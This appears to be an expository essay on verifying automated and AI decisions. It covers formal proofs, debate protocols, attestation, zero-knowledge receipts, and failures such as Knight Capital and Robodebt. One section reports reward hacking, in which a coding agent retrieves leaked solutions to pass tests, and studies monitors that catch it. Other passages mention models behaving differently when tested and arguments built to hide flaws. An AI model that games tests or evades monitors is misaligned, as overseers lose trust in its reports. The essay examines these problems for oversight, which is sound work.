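A gate has to determine on its own whether a request follows the rules. If that takes too much work, an organization can require the decision-maker to supply evidence, and check that evidence instead. This helps only if the evidence takes much less work to check than to produce. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try each prime number in turn, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

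A proof of correctness shows that an answer meets a specification, no matter who produced it or how. A record of execution shows that a computer ran a particular model or rule on particular data, though the result may still be wrong.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

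A person doesn't have to review a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a computer can check every step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small trusted program, called the kernel, to check every proof. The kernel only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

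*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called con-leche accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours of work for a single thread. An older checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. These times don't include compiling the source code.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day after the release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

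### What people still had to read

The kernel can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to confirm one short statement:

if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The negative even numbers are known zeros, and the function has no true value at 1. The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so the proof couldn't rely on a hidden change to a definition.

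A formal statement can look right and be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, which protects the reader. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it.

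Some statements also take a lot of reading. In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The Xena blog reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and that nobody its author had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. When OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it.

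Once people have confirmed the statement, they can ignore how the proof works. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that "only its existence matters." On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis with about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were unchanged, so nobody had to vet them again. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. People can also be sure of a result before they understand it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of the steps it depends on unproved.

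A formal proof doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the argument, and Lean will accept the result as long as it is a valid proof of the theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If an AI decision came with both a formal proof and a written justification, the proof would show that the decision met the specification, but the justification could still be wrong.

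### Bugs in the proof checker

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of the checker nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the problem.

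Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers, arguing that they are a constant burden and fail when needed. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past the main kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI had helped to find more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second proof checker therefore helps if its bugs are different and its users keep it up to date. It protects less well against someone who looks for a proof that exploits a bug in each checker.

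Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

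This requires much less trust than relying on a reviewer to pay attention to 17 million lines. Breitner also writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### Software that comes with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient sets a safety rule, such as that a program must never touch memory outside its own area. The producer then sends the program with a proof that it follows the rule. Before running the program, the recipient's computer works out from the code what must be true for the program to follow the rule, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the rule.

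Writing the proofs used to take too much work for most software. Langley cites seL4, a project to build an operating-system core and prove it correct, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and programming.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives more detail. The projects already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Software turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds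 of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

AI provers now solve nearly all the problems in some older test sets. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that proved or disproved the statement in 597 of 600 problems drawn from industrial software. Earlier systems in the paper's comparison had proved at most 3% of the same set.

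The researchers then built a harder test from ordinary Rust programs, where proofs must handle details such as numbers too large for the computer to store. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). The rate fell to 31.0% for explicit contracts, which state what a program must do. A statement may be true but hard to prove, so a failed attempt is not evidence that the program is wrong. An embedded check that blocked all unproved code would therefore delay many correct programs.

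### Proofs that establish too little

A checker can accept a program just because there is almost nothing to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) rebuilt an existing system in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, the language Amazon used for its authorization engine. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny checked only basics, such as whether the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% had a requirement tied to a separate specification.

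The original system was meant to use tests to check correctness, so the mistake is treating Dafny's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. Some of the other programs also had requirements that were meaningful but not tied to a separate specification.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program without such a tie. Even so, 11.5% of its proved programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. A weak specification can cause this. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

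Even a good specification covers only the properties it states. In a talk titled *Lean* (2026), de Moura presented an AI-written version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It comes with a proof that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof rules out data loss for those files, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the specification.

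Human work therefore shifts from the code to the specification, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also observe in *The proof is in the spec*. GitHub Next's prototype *PDD Kit* (2026) is built around this shift. A team agrees on what the software should do, an AI agent writes the program and a proof, and people read a summary of what the proof covers instead of every line. Where a proof isn't possible, the system relies on tests.

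Most AI decisions are not programs, and many have no exact specification. No formal proof can show that customer 4417's lamp arrived broken.

### Checking by asking questions

A written proof of a long computation can itself be very long. In an interactive proof, the prover commits to an answer, and the verifier then asks questions that the prover could not have predicted.

The simplest example has only one kind of question. Suppose a server multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns the result C. The ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. To check the result, the verifier chooses a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

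A × (B × r) = C × r

Computing each side only requires multiplying tables by a single column, so the test takes about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests with new random columns, and all 20 tests together take less than 1% of the server's work.

Much more general results exist. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) summarizes the best known one. By questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, a verifier can check any computation whose memory use grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if the computation would take astronomically long to run. The verifier's own running time stays within the same kind of limit. In doubly-efficient proofs, the prover's computing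 power is limited too, so a real computer could act as the prover.

These methods need a mathematically exact task. If some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair, the main theorems no longer hold.

### Two AI systems that argue

Debate avoids this by having two provers compete. Suppose a task takes a million steps, some of which call for human judgment. AI system A claims that the answer is yes and writes out every step. System B disputes the answer and points to one step as wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if the step needs judgment. A wins if the step is right, and B wins otherwise. A wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step, so an honest B can always find one to point to. If A is honest and every step is right, A wins whichever step B picks.

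Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any task that takes T steps. The honest side needs about T × log T work, only slightly more than doing the task, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how large T is. The verifier can also question copies of each system that can't communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

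People often disagree, so a second theorem treats a judgment as a probability. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. System A leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the verifier asks people about that study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

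The number of judgments then grows with K² but not with the length of the task. K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. It is low for an average and high for a result that flips whenever any one answer changes. Debate doesn't help much when K is high.

A constant amount of human work can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million human judgments for one disputed step, because the verifier has to estimate the share of people to within a fraction of a percentage point. These constants serve the mathematical proof and are not an estimate of what a real system would need. The theorem shows only that the amount of human work stops growing, not that it is small enough to be practical.

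The theorems also depend on several assumptions:

- The AI systems can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time.
- Both systems can predict accurately how people would judge any step.
- People's judgments define what is right. Whether debate still works when people give wrong answers to some questions is an open problem.
- Training actually produces systems that use the winning strategy. The theorems show that such a strategy exists.

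The first assumption may fail for very capable systems. A dishonest system might construct an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent could not find in a practical amount of time. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem.

People take part only during training. Once the systems are in use, they still debate, but nobody judges. The organization trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw. Each decision then depends on B catching A's errors, but AI models often miss the same errors, so B may not object when A is wrong.

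### Hashes and secure hardware

Records of execution start with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Sutherland published the hash of the 61.6-gigabyte export of the Riemann proof so that people in different places could confirm they were checking the same file.

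The marketplace could use hashes to commit to its decisions. It would hash the record of each of the million takedowns in a month, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash was left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The marketplace would publish the final hash. A seller could then confirm that the tree included the record of a particular takedown by using 20 other hashes, because doubling 20 times gives about a million. If the marketplace later changed a record, the records would no longer match the published hash, but a match doesn't show that a record was true when the marketplace wrote it.

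Secure hardware can provide some of that evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, a process called attestation. An outsider can check the signature, compare the hash with the approved program's hash, and conclude that the approved program produced the output.

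The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Young and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to extract secrets through side channels, such as a chip's timing or power use. An attacker with the signing key could forge attestations for programs that never ran.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof provides similar evidence through mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. An AI company could publish a hash of its model and later prove that this exact model produced a particular answer to a question, while keeping the model secret.

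To do this, the prover turns every arithmetic step of the model into an equation, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and shows that the equations hold at points it couldn't choose in advance. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, so random tests like the one for A × B = C also help here. The verifier's work can be small, but the prover has to do much more than run the model.

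Proving would add much less computation if the company proved only a sample of its answers. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as running the model once. The company first commits to a billion answers with a Merkle tree, and an auditor then picks 300 at random and asks for proofs. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of the answers, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The 300 proofs would take the same computation as 300,000 extra runs, or 0.03% of the computation used to produce the billion answers. A random sample like this would reveal a common practice but would probably miss a handful of altered answers.

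The program being proved can also have a flaw. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a bug that an AI auditor found in OpenVM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries accepted a number from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could pass a cryptographic test with false data. The proving system itself worked and would have correctly proved that a faulty program ran. OpenVM's developers have since fixed the library.

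### Receipts for insurance claims

GaleStorm, the system that Young and colleagues propose for auditing AI decisions, combines these tools. In their main example, an insurer asks the system to check a surgeon's $14,200 claim for operations on both of a patient's knees. An auditing computer applies fixed billing rules and has six AI agents examine the claim, all inside secure hardware. Four agents flag a concern, so the system refers the claim for further review.

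It also issues a receipt with a public part and a private part. The public part contains the verdict, the reasons, the time and a hash of the rules, and the private part contains the medical details and each agent's evidence. Another hash binds the two parts, so nobody can change the private part later without detection. Other computers check the receipt, and the surgeon then has 15 to 60 minutes to dispute the result. If the surgeon doubts that the system compared them fairly with other doctors, an arbiter can order a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the comparison included 347 surgeons in the region without revealing who they are.

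Young and colleagues measured how fast parts of this run:

| Step | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Checking one receipt | 0.003 to 0.007 milliseconds |
| Applying the fixed rules to one claim | 0.009 to 0.023 milliseconds |
| Producing receipts | 38,351 a second |
| Six AI agents examining one claim | 347 milliseconds at best |

At the slower checking speed, one processor could check the receipts for a year's 14 billion claims in about 27 hours. People would need hundreds of millions of hours to review the same claims.

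The researchers conclude that accountability is "effectively free at the margin," but this applies only to the receipts. Running the agents takes about 50,000 times as long as the slowest receipt check. Even with the very small language model used in the test, handling 450 claims a second would take about 156 graphics processors if each handled one claim at a time.

The fixed rules gave identical results in 10,000 runs on both Intel and AMD processors, so anyone can repeat such a check and expect the same answer. The test did not cover the AI agents. Young and colleagues did not measure how often the agents' verdicts are right, or how long the zero-knowledge proofs take to produce and check. They still plan to have testers attack the system, audit its privacy protections, look for side channels in the hardware and simulate the market of people paid to challenge bad verdicts. Young founded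 a company that has applied for patents on parts of the design.

### A perfect record of a bad decision

A valid receipt shows that the system followed its rules, but the rules can be bad. Receipts for Cigna's PxDx denials could have proved that the software compared each claim with the company's list and that a doctor signed the result. Cigna would still have denied the claim of the patient with the vitamin D deficiency, and the receipt for that denial would have been valid.

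GaleStorm could make bad rules harder to notice. To stop fraudsters from learning what triggers an investigation, it can keep the rules secret even from the people who run the auditing computers. Outsiders can confirm that the system applied the same rules to everyone, but they can't check whether those rules are fair. For example, a rule that flagged every claim from one hospital would still produce valid receipts.

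Young and colleagues also argue that attesting every run removes the difference between how an AI system behaves in tests and in use. Attestation can show that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, which prevents a company from secretly substituting another. But the same model can behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, and a record of each run won't prevent that.

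Records are most useful after someone has found a mistake by other means. If a seller's appeal reveals that a takedown relied on an outdated recall list, the hash of that list in each takedown's record shows which other takedowns relied on it, so the marketplace can't quietly leave some of them out when it corrects the mistake.

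## When embedded checks keep up with volume, and when they fail

A record helps people trace a bad decision afterward, while an embedded check can stop it from taking effect. Such a check keeps up with volume if the human work it needs barely grows when the number of decisions does. That work is

hours needed = rule changes × time per change + tests × time per test + cases sent to people × time per case

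Normally, only the time people spend reviewing cases sent to them by the check grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an organization spends 400 hours a year reviewing changes to its rules and 500 hours testing the check, and the check sends one decision in 10,000 to a person for five minutes. With 100 million decisions a year, the total is about 1,700 hours, less than one full-time job. With a billion, the additional cases sent to people raise the total to about 9,200 hours, or 4.6 full-time jobs.

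A check that needs little human work can still fail. The evidence, mostly from accidents and companies' own data, points to six conditions for success:

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The available data can settle whether a decision meets the standard | Apply the rule to past cases using only the data the software will have, and compare the verdicts with those of a full investigation |
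| The check is cheap and fast compared with the decision | Run it at the load of the busiest minute, and see whether it still answers before decisions take effect |
| Nothing can go around it | Compare everything that took effect with everything the check approved, and look for items missing from the second list |
| False alarms don't need a person | Double the volume on paper and count the extra hours of work, including hours that customers would spend |
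| The rule is right, and someone reviews changes to it | Find out who compared the rule with the law or policy behind it, and whether that person could have stopped it |
| Someone measures the check again when the AI or its tasks change | Compare the date of the last measured miss rate with the date of the last change |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router, software that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

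The old code sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new software to replace that code, reusing the same on-switch. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new software. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no procedure requiring it.

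When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and switched on the old code, which kept buying and selling after the orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second and about 19,000 for each customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

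From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, so it relied entirely on a person to notice a problem, but it didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

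Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the router. Its engineers looked for the fault while the market was open. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old code there as well.

### The limits Knight lacked

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market-access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must manage these controls itself, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

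Knight had checks at several earlier points, but the SEC found no adequate check between the router and the market. No automatic limit covered the whole firm, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. A cap on prices didn't apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. Knight lost only about $115 a trade on average, so someone who examined a few trades might have seen nothing alarming, which is why the limits had to apply to the total. If the positions grew at a steady pace, an automatic stop at the account's existing $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second.

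Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. But the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar gaps elsewhere. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the router case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule.

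Requiring such checks doesn't ensure they cover everything. *Market Access Rule*, a publication by FINRA, the organization that supervises US brokers, lists recurring faults in firms' checks. Some firms exempt certain types of orders from their price checks, set unreasonable limits, or let staff change limits during the day without approval.

A check that every decision must pass also has to add little time and cost. Zelkova, Amazon's solver tool for access rules, answers many questions in a fraction of a second, but some take tens of seconds. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode uses so little extra computation that Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for it in August 2026. A check has to be fast even when it is needed most, which is when Knight's monitoring tool was slowest.

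### Robodebt's averages

Knight had no check where it needed one. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software consistently applied an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much welfare. By law, the payment depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer reported for a longer period, often a year. Software compared this total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

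Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income while she receives benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counts $1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits and issues a demand for her to repay some of her benefits.

The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described the scheme's scale in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, officers reviewed the 20,000 or so discrepancies a year that were most likely to involve an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. From September 2016 the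 department sent 20,000 notices a week, enough to cover all the discrepancies in ten months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

An officer who misused an average would have affected only the files they handled, but the software repeated the mistake wherever fortnightly figures were missing. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the system calculated debts and notified people, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Reviewers would have helped only if they had gathered the missing facts, as officers used to do. Checking only the arithmetic would not have caught the mistake, because the arithmetic could be correct, and neither would a formal proof that each debt followed from the department's rule.

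The tax data didn't show in which fortnights people had earned the money. A lawful check would have blocked any debt until someone supplied that information. But getting it would have brought back much of the officers' work, and the expected savings depended on avoiding that work.

Several people and institutions had a chance to stop the rule. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The department then launched the full online system without properly evaluating its pilots. A tribunal cancelled some debts, ruling that an average alone can't prove a debt, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using the rule.

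The national ombudsman, who investigated complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. The government didn't stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that they couldn't prove a debt. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts was raised against about 433,000 people.

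The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that policy proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed a change in the law. Either step would have given outsiders a chance to object to the income averaging before it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

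### Why these failures matter for AI

Neither system used machine learning. Knight's router and Robodebt both followed rules that programmers had written. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says Robodebt "was not technically an AI system."

But the gates that companies now put around AI agents are also ordinary software. People write the rules, install them on servers and decide which limits to connect, so people can make the same mistakes as Knight and the Australian government. And if one model makes millions of decisions, a mistake it has learned can recur in every similar case, as the error in Robodebt did.

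AI mistakes may also be harder to undo. Once lawyers had identified the averaging rule, officials could search for the debts that relied on it, but a mistake an AI has learned may not correspond to any written rule. The royal commission warned that more complex AI could be even more disastrous because of its speed and scale, and because people would find it harder to see where it had gone wrong, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

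### Checks that people switch off

Even a good check fails when people turn it off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks off. Sixty-two percent of all users had either turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

Users also wrote permanent exceptions. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had created a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who had rules allowing every command and another 43% who had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

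If s is the share of actions that bypass a check and m is the check's miss rate, the miss rate of the whole system is

s + (1 − s) × m

Auto mode's AI checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If a quarter of dangerous commands bypassed the checker, 33% would get through in total. A perfect checker would only reduce that to 25%, so having fewer commands bypass the checker would help more than improving it.

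The share of sessions with checks off may not equal the share of dangerous commands that nobody checks. Some people may turn checks off only in a disposable environment where the agent can't do much harm, while others may do it for long jobs they don't watch. The June figures are also from before auto mode became the default, so they don't show how many people still turn checks off.

Auto mode gives people less reason to bypass the checks, because it interrupts them less often. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode ignores users' broadest exceptions, but these apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An organization that wants to prevent this has to take the choice of mode away from individual users or limit what the agent can reach.

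### Who deals with the false alarms

FINRA distinguishes between hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. It recommends that employees record why they released each order and that supervisors review those reasons. These steps make it harder to approve orders without thinking, but the work grows with volume. If a broker sends a million orders a day and a soft block wrongly stops one in a thousand, reviewing the false alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day, or about ten people, and twice as many orders would need 20.

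Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning refusals to the agent. Robodebt was also supposed to need few staff, but the people accused were left to sort out the false alarms. They had to account for income from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Employees left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, but the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

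An automatic refusal after a false alarm therefore does little harm only if the person or program on the other end can easily correct the mistake. A refund agent can resend a request with the right order number in a fraction of a second, but a former café worker whose employer has gone out of business may never find the payslips.

### A rule change that spread in seconds

When every request has to pass a check, a failure in that check can stop them all. On June 12, 2025, a policy change crashed the software that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are within each customer's quota. The new policy contained blank fields by mistake, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region. GitLab, a software company that relies on Google Cloud, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes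 of disruption in its *Incident Review*.

Google had released the checking software gradually, one region at a time. But the faulty part never ran during that release, because only a policy change could trigger it. A new rule can affect as many decisions as new code, so it also needs to be released gradually, with someone watching the results before it spreads.

Knight's mistake was smaller and would have been cheaper to prevent. The SEC concluded that a simple second look at the installation could have revealed the missed server. Even if that check had taken a second technician an hour, it would have cost a tiny fraction of the $460 million Knight lost.

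### Checks that weaken as AI improves

A check can also become less accurate while its rules stay the same, because the AI it checks has changed. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can keep working as a coding agent improves. In training, the agent attempts programming tasks, and software rewards attempts that pass a set of tests. But the tests only approximate what people want. Some of the team's tests checked something unrelated to the task, and others treated a typo as the correct output. As the agent gets better at earning rewards, it can learn to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

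The team had already removed later versions of the code, which could reveal the solution, and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent still retrieved material that revealed the solution. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

The researchers then added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, files and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer looked through a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained without the monitor, on three sets of tasks. The average results were:

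| Share of all attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though about 42% of its passes involved a shortcut.

This is good evidence that passing tests can become a misleading measure. But the updated monitor kept detected shortcuts rare, which counts against the paper's pessimism. The main results compare an updated monitor with no monitor, not with an unchanged one, so they don't show how much the updates helped. The monitor also determined which passes counted as shortcuts. If the agent had learned a trick that neither the monitor nor the reviewer recognized, it would appear in the table as an honest pass.

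The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that the difficulty of verifying what agents did often limits their training more than their raw ability does. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies in which coding tests accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones.

But checkers can improve along with the agents. Wang and colleagues had AI evaluators pick the best of up to four programs written for the same task, then judged each choice with the original software's tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus chose the best program 67.3% of the time, up from 62.6% for the earlier Qwen 3.6 Plus. The evaluator's instructions also mattered. Some early evaluators read the code without running it, and others repaired its bugs before grading it. Better instructions raised one evaluator's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer list of rules then lowered it to 59.6%. Changes to a check therefore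 need measuring too.

Exact rules hold up better than tests that only approximate what people want. A $500 limit on refunds blocks a $650 refund no matter how capable the agent is. But a more capable agent might still find a way around the check, or a harmful action that the rules allow. Whenever the agent changes, an organization has to look for both problems and measure its AI checkers again, using planted errors and a random sample of the decisions they allowed. The yearly review that FINRA recommends for trading limits would be too slow for auto mode's checker, because Anthropic changed the model behind it within months of publishing the checker's miss rate.

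## What the law requires, and who pays for checking

Checking costs money, and a company that skips it may not be the one harmed by the mistakes. Lawmakers can require checks, but few laws require a person to review every decision. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. The EU's data protection law often requires that a person be available to anyone who objects to an automated decision. California goes further and requires that a clinician make the decision whenever care is denied on medical grounds.

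### The AI Act: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which the law defines mostly by their use. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Models that take down car-seat listings and agents that refund broken lamps generally don't count as high-risk.

Developers must design each high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, reverse its output and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

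None of this requires a person to review each decision. A bank could let software decide most loan applications, send the uncertain ones to staff, check a random sample, and give a trained manager the power to overrule the software or shut it down. Gates and AI checkers could help that manager but not replace them.

A stop button may be too slow on its own. Knight Capital's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so a person who took a minute to react would have let almost 90,000 through. At that speed, people need an automatic limit that halts the system before anyone understands the problem.

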